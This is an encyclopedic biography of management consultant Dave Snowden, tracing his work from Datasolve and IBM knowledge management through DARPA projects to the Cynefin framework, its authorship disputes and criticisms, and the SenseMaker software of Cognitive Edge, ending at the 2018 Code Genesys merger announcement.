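# Dave Snowden: a career from IBM knowledge management to The Cynefin Company

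## Education, Data Sciences and the IBM years, 1975 to 2004

Dave Snowden (born 1954) is a Welsh management consultant and researcher. He is best known for the Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how cause and effect work in them and pairs each kind with its own way of making decisions. He founded The Cynefin Company, a consulting and software firm, and is its chief scientific officer. Earlier, he worked in computer services, first at the British firm Datasolve, then at its successor Data Sciences, and from the mid-1990s at IBM, which he left in 2004.

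Readers need four terms to follow Snowden's career. Knowledge management is the practice of helping an organisation keep, share and use what its people know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as an engineer's feel for a pump that is about to fail. Sense-making is how people come to understand a situation well enough to act in it. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change one another, so nobody can predict its behaviour from the parts. A market is a complex adaptive system because every buyer and seller keeps adjusting to the others, unlike the parts of a car engine, which a mechanic can take apart and put back together.

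Snowden is the main source for these years, mostly through blog posts he wrote long afterwards. Company records and the trade press confirm the outline of his account but fewer of the details.

### Datasolve and decision support

Snowden earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Lancaster in 1975 and an MBA at Middlesex Polytechnic in 1985. In *Twelvetide 20:06 Narrative appreciated* (2020), a post on The Cynefin Company's blog, he recalled concentrating on aesthetics and ethics in his philosophy degree. He also counted his school training in rhetoric, and the competitive debating that followed, as background to his later work with stories.

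Snowden moved into software after three years as a company's development accountant. In *Everything is fragmented*, his column for the trade magazine KMWorld, he wrote that his new employer had a contract to supply someone with the right qualifications, and that he was the first such person to turn up in a year of looking. He joined on a Monday, took a three-day course in the programming language FCS, and met the client on the fourth day as the firm's expert. The column doesn't name the employer, but in *The Origins of Cynefin*, a 2010 Cognitive Edge blog series, he wrote that he had programmed in FCS at Datasolve. His clients there included Guinness, the shipping line Maersk, the textile group Tootal and the Vestey family.

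Snowden built decision support systems for clients, programs that let managers work through figures and options before choosing. The first ones dealt with financial management and later ones with stock forecasting and inventory. Software teams usually agreed a full specification before writing the code, but Snowden found this impossible because no client had ever had such a system. When asked what they wanted, users described what they already did. So he talked to them in accountants' language, built a module with their real data, showed it to them, and changed it as they found new uses for it. After about a year, the client had an application that neither side could have specified at the start.

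Snowden told this story in KMWorld some twenty years after the event to illustrate complex adaptive systems, which may partly explain why it is so neat. By his account, the working method it describes later influenced the DSDM Consortium, an industry body that set standards for rapid software development before the "agile" methods of the 2000s.

No firm called Data Sciences existed in 1984, although short biographies usually have Snowden working there from that year until January 1997. Datasolve and Software Sciences were separate businesses in 1984, and Tech Monitor later described both as units of the software group owned by Thorn EMI, the British electronics and music company. Staff and management bought the group for £82 million, and Tech Monitor reported that it would trade as Data Sciences from 1 August, with 1,950 employees. The year was 1991, according to the UK company register at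 Companies House, whose entry *Company Overview for DATA SCIENCES UK LIMITED (01142842)* lists the firm as Software Sciences Limited until that date. When the company was preparing to float, Tech Monitor explained that the "Data" in its name came from Datasolve. So Snowden probably joined Datasolve in 1984.

### The matrix of known and unknown

At Data Sciences in the mid-1990s, Snowden moved from building systems to thinking about strategy, and drew a grid he later called the uncertainty matrix. One axis measures how well decision-makers understand their situation, and the other how sure they are of the effects of their decisions.

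| | Sure of the situation | Unsure of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure of what a decision will do** | Known knowns | Unknown knowns |
| **Unsure of what a decision will do** | Known unknowns | Unknown unknowns |

In the top right cell, "unknown knowns", Snowden put cases where managers do not understand what is going on but can make a move that will almost certainly do no harm and will teach them something. Other writers use the term for things people know without realising it. Snowden later saw in this cell an early form of the "safe-to-fail" experiment, a trial small enough that failure does little harm. In the bottom right cell, managers understand neither their position nor their options. This cell increasingly interested him, for its opportunities as well as its threats.

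Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made "known unknowns" famous in 2002. Snowden wrote on the Cognitive Edge blog that his matrix was older and that he had shown it in Washington before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He did not say that Rumsfeld got it from him. His only complaint was that he had to stop using the phrase for some years afterwards.

The mid-1990s date for the matrix rests on Snowden's memory. *The Paradox of Story* (Snowden, 1999) contains a related "Uncertainty Matrix", whose sides are uncertainty of objective and uncertainty of capability. Snowden's dates are sometimes imprecise. For example, he excused his taste for two-by-two grids in this period by saying he was not long out of an MBA, but his degree dates from 1985.

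His other project at Data Sciences was a programme called Genus. It combined rapid development with building software from reusable "objects" and wrapping clients' old systems so that new programs could work with them. Data Sciences came close to collapse in 1993. In The Cynefin Company's *Symbiosis* (2013) he called Genus one of the main drivers of its recovery, while the trade press credited the rescue to Andy Roberts, the chief executive Data Sciences hired from the computer maker ICL.

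Data Sciences was about to float on the stock market when IBM announced, on 4 March 1996, that IBM UK would buy it for £95 million and take on £3.9 million of debt. These figures come from System House's *A merger, a demerger, two floats and a new UK Number One* (1996), a report in a newsletter on the British computer services industry. People at IBM later told Snowden that Genus had been a main reason for the purchase, but he did not believe them and suspected that somebody had sales targets to meet. System House (1996) gave a broader motive, which was that IBM wanted to build up its systems integration and consulting business. With Data Sciences included, IBM could advertise itself by the end of the year as the largest computer services company in the UK. The revenue figures in System House (1996) supported that claim, with a combined £559 million for 1995 against £525 million for its rival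 EDS.

Snowden came with the purchase. He has said that IBM would never have hired him otherwise.

### Stories and tacit knowledge at IBM

In 1997 IBM Global Services set up a Knowledge and Differentiation Programme in Europe under Snowden. According to Cognitive Edge's summary of his chapter *Tools for Chief Knowledge and Learning Officers*, its staff borrowed from anthropology, medieval history and complexity science, and made particular use of storytelling. The small team sat in the marketing department.

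Knowledge management was then in fashion, and most of the money went on technology. Companies asked staff to write down what they knew and put the results in databases. Snowden belonged to a minority who thought this overlooked how people make decisions, a division he described in *Transcript of Episode 11*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast. He objected partly to the effort of writing knowledge down, which grows as the writer and reader share less background. A note to oneself can be three words long, while the effort of writing for a reader who shares no background has no limit. Writing knowledge down is worthwhile only within a narrow range of shared background.

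By 2004, doubts about early knowledge management had gained acceptance. IBM's *Business Knowledge Management* (2004), a study for the European Commission, concluded that early projects had relied too heavily on the internet and related technology and that the field had not delivered all it had promised. Snowden co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his view.

People tend to answer poorly when asked in general terms what they know, because much of it comes to mind only when they need it. Snowden used stories to get round this problem. Telling a story about a decision prompts people to recall what happened and what they did, and an interviewer can then pick out the knowledge they used. Snowden's group first collected stories to map what people in a company knew, and only later became interested in narrative as a subject. He described this history in Cognitive Edge's *Twelvetide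 20:05 Narrative the early years* (2020).

The most instructive early project concerned IBM's own sales teams. A bid for a large outsourcing contract could cost millions of dollars and make or ruin a career, and it ended in a clear win or loss. The researchers used the same script to collect stories from bid teams before and after the teams learned the result. The earlier stories were rich and exploratory, and left several explanations open. The later stories were narrower, with losing teams reworking the past into excuses and winning teams reducing it to a story of overcoming obstacles. One recommendation was that IBM break up the winning teams, keep together any losing team that had learned something, and fire the teams that had only excuses.

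Snowden does not give the number of teams or explain how the richness of a story was judged, so this is a practitioner's observation rather than an experimental result. It is plausible, since people who know how something ended tend to remember the earlier events as pointing to that outcome. He concluded that researchers should collect accounts as close to the event as possible, preferably in journals that people keep as they work. That idea later went into SenseMaker, his firm's software for collecting stories.

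Snowden's suspicion of experts led to other techniques in the same years. An expert interviewer hears what he expects, and the person answering leaves out whatever both of them take for granted. In what Snowden called naive interviewing, people who plainly did not know the answers asked the questions. Engineering students interviewed engineers in the North Sea, and children on work experience conducted interviews elsewhere. Snowden spent a week as a kind of apprentice among water company engineers, doing the dirtiest work, and claimed to have got more useful material from it than a large consulting team had gathered in months. He also noticed that people often lied when told to tell the truth, but revealed more when invited to make something up. He therefore had teams that had failed tell the story of how they had succeeded, and vice versa.

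### The Institute for Knowledge Management

Snowden describes almost constant conflict during his time at IBM. His marketing team needed to try out new methods on clients, which put it in competition with IBM's consultants. He says that he refused to write papers for a senior manager to publish as his own, and that he was nearly dismissed three times. On one of those occasions, he says, an invitation to teach a seminar with the management writer Peter Drucker saved his job. This is only his side of the story. He also told it after the outcome was known, and his study of the bid teams gives reason to treat such retrospective accounts with care.

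Snowden's way out was a transfer to the Institute for Knowledge Management (IKM), a research body that IBM and its subsidiary Lotus had founded in 1999 and that outside organisations could join. KMWorld's *Vendors, consortiums scramble to define standards for KM* put the membership fee at up to $75,000 a year and named General Motors, Xerox and the World Bank among the first members. Ed Swanstrom, head of the rival Knowledge Management Consortium, told the magazine that the IKM was vendor-driven and in no sense scientific. He had a competing standard to promote, but the IKM existed partly to build a market for IBM's products, and the same article linked it to sales of IBM's database software and Lotus Notes.

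Laurence Prusak, an IBM consultant, was co-director of the IKM, and his Columbia University staff page describes him as its founder. He had earlier run research at a similar centre inside the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. He and Snowden agreed that decision support took more than a well-stocked database. Snowden says that until he transferred, colleagues accused Prusak of betrayal whenever the two talked. Snowden became a director of the IKM in 2000. Most biographies describe the post as European, but he says it covered Europe and Australasia. He had nearly left to head marketing for Ernst & Young's British services business, and stayed partly because the IKM's member companies wanted him to.

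The position gave him an audience outside IBM and some freedom to hire. Cynthia Kurtz, a researcher who worked with him on the Cynefin framework, recalled in her 2011 blog post *Whose truths are these?* (Story Colored Glasses) that she came to the IKM as a contractor in April 2001. Snowden also contributed to the institute's published work. WIPO's library record for *Creating Value with Knowledge*, a collection of IBM research on knowledge, lists him beside Prusak and includes storytelling among the book's topics.

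### Stories for DARPA

By Snowden's account, the CIA was a member of IKM, and through it he met John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. Poindexter was by then involved with DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Snowden joined a two-day selection meeting near Washington, where he argued that analysts could use stories to settle disagreements and to pick up weak signals, the small early signs of a threat that seem obvious only in hindsight. Others there saw stories as a way to get a message across. He won a contract for part of a programme called Genoa.

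Tom Armour, who managed the programme for DARPA, described its purpose in a 2002 speech, *Genoa II*. Genoa organised intelligence analysts who were used to working alone into teams, and gave them software to help them find information, reason about it systematically and keep what they learned for later teams. Armour said it produced deeper understanding but was slow. Its successor was to be faster and to bring in senior policymakers.

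Snowden's part began with American history, which he and his colleagues reduced to a set of typical situations he called situational archetypes. They then picked a group of people with violently opposed political views, who discussed a current problem by comparing it with the archetypes instead of arguing about it directly. According to Snowden, the group reached a consensus. This was presumably because people who cannot agree about a current issue may still agree on which past episode it resembles, and can work forward from there. He also presented the Cynefin framework to Poindexter, whose first response, as Snowden remembers it, was that it explained fifty years of failure in American foreign policy.

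The project finished in Arlington, next to the Pentagon, on 10 September 2001. Snowden flew home that night and heard about the attacks on his car radio. He credits the archetype exercise with winning the work that followed under Genoa II. There, he and Kurtz developed a method they named Human Augmented Reasoning through Patterning. He chose the words for their initials, HARP, because the harp is the national instrument of Wales.

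It is hard to judge how much this mattered to DARPA. Armour mentioned neither Snowden nor IBM in his speech, and Snowden's recollections give no figures for the size of the group or the strength of the agreement. The programme did overlap with his interests. Armour described analysts' work as "sensemaking", and the digital-rights group EFF found that DARPA was considering knowledge management and corporate memory for Genoa II. Snowden later co-wrote a chapter on counter-terrorism for a 2006 book on government uses of information technology. The money mattered at least as much to his career as the results did. He wrote in Cognitive Edge's obituary of Armour that Genoa was the first programme to fund the use of narrative and complexity techniques against terrorism, and the DARPA contract kept his group going through IBM's next reorganisation.

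### The Cynefin Centre and the exit from IBM

In August 2001 IBM bought a small strategy firm, Mainspring. That October it merged Mainspring's research with the IKM and a third unit to form the Institute for Business Value, which published studies for senior executives. Snowden attributed the merger to politics. He thought the IKM had been succeeding, called its replacement a body without focus or leadership, and said that his internal contract ended abruptly when the new institute began. IBM may also have merged the groups because, after buying Mainspring, it had three of them doing related research.

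Snowden found money for a unit of his own, the Cynefin Centre for Organisational Complexity, which opened inside IBM Global Services in 2002. KMWorld's *The Cynefin Centre* traced it to the narrative and complexity work at the IKM. The Centre's remit was wider than the IKM's. Snowden wanted to apply the same ideas to strategy and decision-making, and to problems such as joining two organisations with different cultures, an example he gave to the New Zealand magazine Management. DARPA work provided most of the Centre's funding for about a year. IBM then made it an "emergent business unit", with a budget and staff, and the team began running training courses.

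Snowden co-wrote the European Commission study during this period. It describes the Cardiff-based Centre as one of Europe's leading centres for new approaches to knowledge management. His involvement means the praise counts for little, but the commissioned study shows that the Centre was winning outside research work within a year of opening.

Snowden wrote in 2010 that the Centre lost a political fight inside IBM towards the end of 2003, but he left the details for another time. IBM offered him early retirement when he turned fifty in 2004, and he accepted. The Centre became independent of IBM that July, according to KMWorld. Snowden continued working with Kurtz, at first with support from his DARPA contacts. About a year later, he and Steve Bealing, a colleague from the Centre, set up Cognitive Edge.

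## The Cynefin framework: what it says, how it developed and who made it

Cynefin, pronounced ku-NEV-in, is a Welsh word usually translated as "habitat". Snowden uses it to mean the many roots people have in culture, religion, place and tribe, which influence them in ways they never fully know.

The Cynefin framework has five domains, each with an order in which managers should act. The names of most have changed since 2003.

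| Domain | Earlier names | Cause and effect | Order of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Known, simple, obvious | Stable and evident to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond |
| **Complicated** | Knowable | Stable, but finding the links takes analysis or expertise | Sense, analyse, respond |
| **Complex** | None | Visible only in hindsight, and patterns may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond |
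| **Chaotic** | Chaos | No link that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond |
| **Confusion** | Disorder | Nobody knows, or people disagree about, which of the other four applies | Split the situation into parts and assign each to a domain |

In their 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, Snowden and the American consultant Mary Boone illustrate the clear domain with loan payments. A clerk notices that a borrower has paid too little, checks the loan documents to see what kind of case it is, and applies the rule. Best practice works here because the same cause keeps producing the same effect. In the complicated domain there may be several good answers. A driver, for example, can hear the engine knocking but needs a mechanic to find out why.

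Analysis fails in the complex domain because the situation is a complex adaptive system and reacts to whatever the manager does. In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), Kurtz and Snowden describe West Point graduates who had to run playtime at a kindergarten. They set objectives, prepared backup plans and tried to direct the children, but the result was chaos. Experienced teachers allow some freedom at the start, then encourage the play they like and break up the play they don't. In the framework's terms, the teachers probe before they respond. A manager would likewise run several safe-to-fail experiments and expand the ones that went well.

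Chaotic situations leave no time for experiments, so the manager acts at once to reduce the turbulence, sees what has become stable, and works from there. Confusion is harder to notice, because people tend to read a situation in the way that suits their skills. Kurtz and Snowden observed that those who like stable order want to enforce rules, experts want more data, politicians want more contacts, and would-be dictators want control.

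After seven people were murdered at a restaurant in Palatine, Illinois, in January 1993, deputy police chief Walter Gasior had to work in four domains at once. He spoke to the media immediately to stem panic (chaotic), kept the department's routine work going (clear), and called in experts (complicated). The hardest part was calming the town over the following weeks, when parents were afraid to send their children to school (complex). He set up a forum where parents, pupils, teachers and business owners could share their worries and hear the facts. Snowden and Boone argue that telling people to carry on would have reassured nobody, and that Gasior might have lost his credibility if he had sent experts to declare the town safe. The framework did not exist in 1993, so the case illustrates the domains but is not evidence that using them helps.

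### The fold and the boundaries

Most boundaries in the framework allow gradual movement. For example, an engineering problem moves from complicated to clear once experts have turned their solution into a routine. By contrast, Snowden compares the boundary between clear and chaotic to a cliff, which is easy to fall off and hard to climb back up. He draws it as a small fold at the bottom of the diagram.

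Organizations fall from the clear domain into chaos through complacency. When procedures have worked for a long time, managers stop looking for signs that conditions have changed and explain away the ones they see. Kurtz and Snowden argued that the risk of collapse grows with the length of the stable period. After a collapse, people will often accept harsh new rules, which may also grow rigid and fail. The slower way back to order is through the complex domain, where managers let new patterns form before fixing any of them in place. To prevent a collapse, Snowden and Boone suggest giving dissenters a way to raise concerns, anonymously if necessary.

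Many users treat the domains as boxes and sort their problems into them. Snowden accepted this as legitimate in the 2010 Cognitive Edge series on the framework's origins, and said it was enough for a lot of users. Sorting this way is quick, but people can go on using a label after the situation has changed. Snowden prefers to have a group work out the boundaries from its own stories.

First, the group collects up to several hundred short accounts of key moments in the organisation's past, and of pasts and futures it might have had. Without hearing about the framework, participants choose four for the corners of a large wall: the case with the most self-evident answer, one that experts should have been able to solve, one that made sense only in hindsight, and the most random event. They place every other account according to how closely it resembles each of these four. They then lay ribbons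 around the accounts that clearly belong together, which usually leaves a large area of confusion in the middle. They argue over those accounts, splitting some of them, until the boundaries meet. Snowden removes all marker pens from the room beforehand so that no dominant participant can simply draw the lines.

At one session Kurtz and Snowden ran, the chaotic corner contained only accidents that the participants had been told to invent. "We are being complacent, aren't we?" one participant said. They probably would not have noticed this if they had started with a ready-made grid. Snowden still wants definite boundaries by the end of the exercise, because people given a sliding scale from stable to chaotic settle wherever they feel comfortable.

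### From SECI to the crisis guide

Snowden developed the framework partly in reaction to the SECI model of Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar. Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the model famous in their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*. SECI stands for four steps in which people share tacit knowledge by working together (socialisation), put it into words (externalisation), combine it with other written knowledge (combination), and absorb the result through practice until it is tacit again (internalisation).

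Companies eagerly adopted the second step. In *New Wine in Old Wineskins*, Snowden objected that this step is impossible for some tacit knowledge, is costly, and can make an organisation less flexible. He added that communities hold knowledge that no collection of individual records can reproduce. He also called SECI "much misused", so his criticism was partly of the people who used it.

Snowden started from the I-Space, a model by the management theorist Max Boisot. Boisot pictured knowledge inside a cube whose three axes measure how far people have codified it, how abstract it is, and how widely it has spread. Personal experience is hard to share, but it spreads more easily once people have codified it and made it abstract. Those who receive it then turn it back into concrete practice.

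Snowden crossed the abstraction axis with a second one, which ran from teaching cultures to learning cultures. This gave him four settings for sharing knowledge: company-wide basics such as expenses rules, professional communities, informal networks, and new situations for which nobody yet has a vocabulary. These settings resemble the later domains, but he has written that Cynefin really began only when he brought in complex adaptive systems.

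The framework's start date therefore depends on what counts as its first version. Snowden dates the first models named Cynefin to 1999, when he drew them as crosses, and calls a chapter in the 2000 book *Knowledge Horizons* their first serious publication. He also remembers that a July 2000 conference paper, "Cynefin, a Sense of Time and Place", had more or less the 2003 diagram.

Snowden devised the orders of action during an argument with Stephen Haeckel at an IBM laboratory. Haeckel, who urged companies to "sense and respond" in his book *Adaptive Enterprise*, saw no need to separate knowable systems from unknowable ones. Frustrated, Snowden drew the framework on the wall and wrote a different order of action for each of the four domains. He put sensing first only in the two ordered domains, the only places he thought Haeckel's approach would work.

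In *Complex Acts of Knowing*, Snowden (2002) published the five-domain version with the fold. He used it to describe how knowledge moves through a company. New ideas form in informal networks (complex), and the useful ones pass to formal expert groups (complicated). A small part of this knowledge becomes routine (clear). The company occasionally breaks up the expert groups, briefly entering chaos, so that new networks can form. Snowden also rejected the common argument that organisations behave like ant colonies or flocks of birds, because people can agree to create order.

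Kurtz and Snowden turned this into a general approach to strategy in 2003. They challenged three assumptions: that human affairs have an underlying order, that people choose rationally, and that everything other people do is deliberate. They added the workshop method, a set of named movements between domains, and an account of how people are connected in each domain. In the clear domain, people have strong ties to a centre that directs them and weak ties to one another. Both kinds of tie are strong in the complicated domain and weak in the chaotic one. In the complex domain, people have strong ties to one another but weak ties to the centre. Managers can therefore try to move a situation from one domain to another by building some ties and cutting others.

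The 2003 names mixed what people can find out ("known" and "knowable") with how a system behaves ("complex" and "chaotic"). Kurtz and Snowden did this on purpose, because they thought that what matters in an ordered situation is whether anyone has the answer yet. Boisot thought it was a confusion. Snowden was never very happy with it, and later replaced "known" and "knowable" with "simple" and "complicated". He also redefined the domains by constraint. An ordered system constrains its members, a chaotic one leaves them unconstrained, and in a complex one the members and the system shape each other.

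Snowden and Boone brought the framework to a general business audience in 2007. They gave leaders a table of duties and danger signals for each domain, and reused "known unknowns", a term from Snowden's Data Sciences matrix, as a label for the complicated domain. Snowden later compared this work to adding a deck cabin to a ship to make visiting managers more comfortable. The "simple" domain became "obvious" in 2014 and later "clear". *Cynefin: Weaving Sense-Making into the Fabric of Our World*, a 2020 collection by Snowden and other practitioners, added accounts of how people had used the framework.

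In 2021 the European Commission published a field guide to managing crises, which Snowden wrote with Alessandro Rancati. The guide added a sequence of four stages, which Jackson (2021) summarised in *A Critical Systems Thinking overview*. Leaders first assess whether existing procedures can cope and, if not, tighten constraints to gain some control, as governments did in the pandemic by closing borders. They then adapt by loosening constraints and using informal teams to look for options. Third, they "exapt", putting existing roles and processes to new uses. Finally they "transcend", settling into a new normal while keeping enough variety for the next crisis.

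### Who made it

Kurtz gave her account in her 2011 post on Story Colored Glasses, and Snowden replied in the comments. She said she had no part in creating the versions that existed before she came to the IKM, but she called herself co-creator of the 2003 version and said she had written most of the text. According to her, Snowden offered her first authorship because he was presenting the framework in keynote speeches, where audiences assumed it was all his. He agreed that the 2003 paper was a co-creation and "a step change in the framework's history".

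Snowden and Kurtz disagreed about her part in the 2002 paper. Snowden said he wrote it over one weekend in early January, from his 2000 paper and his notes of criticisms by Boisot and another management scholar, J. C. Spender. Kurtz described her role as between contributor and co-creator. She had found the transcript of a talk with the same title that he gave in March 2002. It referred to her work, and she thought the paper resembled the talk as much as it did the 2000 paper. Snowden replied that the talk came after the paper. But even by his dates, he wrote the paper months after they had presented the framework together at an IKM workshop in mid-2001, so she probably influenced it, though it is hard to say how much. Kurtz also found a January 2001 draft by Snowden that persuaded her the four domain names were his. She said so, which makes the rest of her account more credible.

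Kurtz and Snowden also remembered different origins for the fold. Kurtz recalled proposing a rift between known and chaos in a 2001 document, which Snowden ignored until he became interested in catastrophe theory in 2002. That theory, developed by the mathematician René Thom, describes how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps. Snowden credited Boisot, who he said suggested using Thom's theory at an Academy of Management meeting in 2001. This was the same year as Kurtz's document, so she and Boisot may have proposed the idea independently. Kurtz thought it would be funny if Snowden had ignored them both at the same time. Neither Kurtz nor Snowden produced a dated drawing that would settle the question.

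Snowden named the framework and developed its early version, drawing heavily on Boisot's work. Kurtz has a strong claim to half the credit for the 2003 version, but the phrase "Snowden's Cynefin framework" leaves her out.

### Criticism and evidence

Snowden has complained most sharply about people who use the framework as a two-by-two grid. One consultant assigned data, information, knowledge and wisdom to one domain each, which put wisdom in chaos and data in only one domain. Milder versions of this are common. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) quotes the statistician Simon French, who lists the four domains as categories of uncertainty to help analysts choose a modelling approach. That is a reasonable use, but it leaves out confusion, the fold and the group discussion. Users are hardly the only ones to blame, since most managers met the framework in a magazine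 article with a table of four contexts.

In a 2010 book on systems methods, Bob Williams and Richard Hummelbrunner called terms such as "known", "knowable", "sense" and "categorise" ambiguous. Kurtz and Snowden had partly answered this in 2003 by explaining that "known" meant known to the organisation or society, not to each individual. A later renaming of the domains removed "known" and "knowable". A deeper ambiguity remains over whether a situation has a correct domain. In 2003 the framework was mainly about how people perceive a situation, and two groups could place the same issue in different domains and learn from the difference. In the 2007 version, a leader could misread the context, which implies that there is a correct reading.

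The consultant Tom Graves praised the framework in Tetradian's *More on chaos and Cynefin* (2010), but thought its users had paid very little attention to the chaotic domain. In 2024 Snowden conceded on his blog that he may have been overconfident in thinking the word "chaotic" was clear, and distinguished several of its meanings.

Other critics think the framework leaves out power. In *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, Emiliani proposes a sixth, "closed" domain for the institutional power that surrounds leaders, and separate frameworks for leaders and workers. Mike Jackson, a British systems theorist, said the 2021 field guide had nothing on conflicts of interest or discrimination. His main objection was to Snowden's reliance on natural science. He argued that people act together because they share meanings and intentions, which concepts from physics or biology cannot explain. He also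 found it strange that the guide ignored established systems methods whose authors Snowden acknowledged as influences.

Snowden replied in Cognitive Edge's *science as a counter factual* that he often drew on philosophers such as Heidegger and Deleuze. He used natural science as an "enabling constraint", meaning that facts about how people make decisions should guide the choice of methods. Jackson then conceded that his line about Snowden needing social theory had been "too loose", but this does not resolve Jackson's point about power.

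The thin evidence for the framework is a more serious problem. A Lund University course page, *The Cynefin Framework*, reports the criticism that the framework's support is mostly anecdotal. In *Diagnostic Reasoning in Internal Medicine*, Corazza and Lenti (2021) apply the framework to patients with several interacting illnesses, but they also write that "scientific proof of its validity has yet to be provided" (quoted by Product on Purpose).

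Published studies mostly use the framework to interpret data. *Make it complicated* (2019) examined changes in a hospital's obstetrics and gynaecology department through interviews, observation and 86 documents, from which the researchers drew 1,100 coded items. *Amidst Uncertainty -- or Not?* (2021) used the domains to analyse decisions in software start-ups, and challenged the assumption that such firms work mainly between the complex and chaotic domains. Both studies took the domains as given, so neither could show whether these domains are the right ones.

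Kurtz and Snowden wrote that the framework's value lay less in "empirical verifications" than in its effect on people's ability to make sense of situations and decide. Researchers could test that effect by giving the framework to some teams and a different planning method to others, then comparing their decisions. A limited search found no such trial. Snowden and Boone's article reports a fall of up to 50% in hospital-acquired infections, but the project behind that figure used "positive deviance", a separate method in which staff look for solutions that already work for their colleagues.

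## Cognitive Edge and The Cynefin Company since 2004

When Snowden left IBM, he had a following of people trained in his methods, but no company. Sources disagree about when the Cynefin Centre became independent. CAST's *David Snowden* (2017), a speaker biography for a software-testing conference, gives July 2005. KMWorld gives July 2004, which is more likely because its article appeared in 2005 and said the change had happened the year before. The 2005 date may instead refer to Cognitive Edge, the firm Snowden set up with Steve Bealing.

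Sources give different founding years for the firm. The firm uses 2005, but Gurteen Knowledge's directory entry, *Cognitive Edge*, gives 2006. The entry is about Cognitive Edge Pte Ltd, the Singapore company. The business has a second legal entity, Cognitive Edge Ltd, so the two dates may refer to different companies.

The Cynefin Company's "About" page lists Snowden as the only founder, but he wrote on the Cognitive Edge blog in 2010 that the company would not have been viable without Bealing. The two were joint majority shareholders, with Bealing looking after the business and Snowden the ideas.

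### Free methods and a network of practitioners

Snowden wanted to compete with the big consulting firms without building one. In 2005 he compared his approach to Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. A network of independent consultants would use and improve a common set of methods, which anyone could download free and reuse under the terms of a Creative Commons licence. Cynthia Kurtz led the work of writing up the methods.

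By then about 1,000 people had attended workshops or courses, and about 100 were certified in the methods, according to KMWorld. Mary Lee Kennedy, who had run a knowledge network group at Microsoft, was setting up a North American branch with Cory Costanzo, formerly of IBM. Three people at the University of Greenwich led the work in Europe, and members of the Society for Organizational Learning Australia were building the network in Asia and the Pacific. Some large consulting firms also saw the network as a useful addition to what they could already do.

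Snowden said that the network would train clients to do the work themselves. "We've removed the role of the outside expert," he told KMWorld, meaning the academic or consultant who interprets an organisation's data for it. This continued his earlier experiments with naive interviewers. Because Cognitive Edge gave away its methods and taught clients to manage without it, it needed something else to sell, so it sold training and software. It also held patents and trademarks, which later became part of a legal dispute.

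Cognitive Edge put its headquarters in Singapore. Snowden flew some 900,000 miles in the year before the KMWorld article and spent much of that time there, and the country's Ministry of Defence had recently made him an adviser on sense-making. In 2010 he wrote that the Singapore government and the Arlington Institute, an American futures research group, were both part of the story of the firm's founding, but he left that story for another time.

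### How SenseMaker works

By 2005, the Centre had found outside investment for a suite of software, which it planned to launch at the KMWorld conference that November. Its intended uses included retaining the knowledge of an ageing workforce, improving employees' health and safety habits, and detecting weak signals. The programs would arrange material so that users could spot patterns themselves, rather than interpreting it for them.

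SenseMaker, the firm's main software product, follows the same principle. *Dave Snowden*, a biography from the Ukrainian business school LvBS, credits him with originating SenseMaker's design and calls the software the world's first distributed ethnography tool. Ethnographers traditionally live among the people they study and interpret what they see, but with SenseMaker the people being studied supply both the observations and the first interpretation.

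A project begins with an open prompt, such as asking employees to describe a recent moment at work that they would mention to a friend thinking of joining the company. Each person tells a short story and then answers questions about it. Some questions use a sliding scale between two extremes. Others use a triangle with a possible answer at each corner, and the person places a marker nearer to the corners that fit the story best.

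The software turns each marker's position into numbers. On a triangle, a marker at one corner scores 100 for that answer and 0 for the other two, while a marker in the middle scores about 33 for each. Once many people have answered, an analyst can plot the stories together, look for clusters and gaps, and read the stories in the clusters. No expert has to decide beforehand what each story is about.

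Slides from a talk in Brazil by Snowden (2014) include a worked example. One question asked what motivated the key behaviours in a story, with "completing on time" as a possible answer. Another asked what shaped people's actions, with "deeply held values and principles" among the answers. Snowden plotted the scores for these two answers against each other as a landscape, with height showing the density of stories. Hardly any stories scored high on both finishing on time and acting on principle.

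A manager could learn from that gap, perhaps that staff feel deadlines push their principles aside, but the plot cannot show whether deadlines cause this. The gap could also be due to chance. If a tenth of 200 stories scored high on each answer and the two answers were unrelated, only about two stories would score high on both, so an almost empty corner would mean little. With 2,000 stories, about 20 would be expected, and an empty corner would be much harder to dismiss.

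Another slide showed stories that tellers rated negative or strongly negative separately from those they rated positive or strongly positive, with each group plotted on "doing it right" and "an intense drive to achieve". Comparisons like this are probably more useful than a single landscape, because if good and bad experiences form different patterns, managers can ask what would produce more stories like the good ones.

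The Cynefin Company's *Making Sense of Complexity*, the firm's home page, claims that self-interpretation reduces researcher bias and that SenseMaker reveals things that surveys, interviews and dashboards often miss. The first claim is reasonable in that an analyst who never labels the stories cannot label them to suit a theory. But somebody still chooses the prompt and the corners of each triangle, and a concern that fits none of the corners will not show up in the numbers. Somebody also has to explain the landscape, as Snowden did with written observations on his slides. Because a triangle's three scores always add up to the same total, a marker in the middle can mean that all three answers mattered a great deal or that none mattered much.

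The second claim is harder to judge. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people both SenseMaker and a good conventional survey, then check whether the extra findings were true and useful. The stories give SenseMaker an advantage over a survey with only ratings, since a manager who sees an odd cluster can read what those people wrote. But an ordinary survey with a few open questions offers some of the same benefit.

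Estuarine mapping, a later method, helps a group decide what to change. The group lists the things that shape its situation, such as rules, habits and budgets, and places each on a grid by how much energy and time it would take to change. It then marks off what it cannot change, looks for anything that could change too easily, and plans small actions on the rest.

### The failed merger with Code Genesys

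By 2018 the division of work between Snowden and Bealing had broken down. Bealing was still involved but no longer in a leadership role, and Snowden felt he had been running both the business and the research for too long. He thought this had harmed the company and left him too little time to write and experiment.

In May 2018 Cognitive Edge and the software firm Code Genesys announced that they would merge their operations. Gurteen (2018) reported in *Cognitive Edge and Code Genesys to Combine Operations* that the merged company would keep the name Cognitive Edge. Ajay Reddy of Code Genesys would be chief executive and Snowden chief scientific officer, a role that would have returned Snowden to overseeing the company's ideas.

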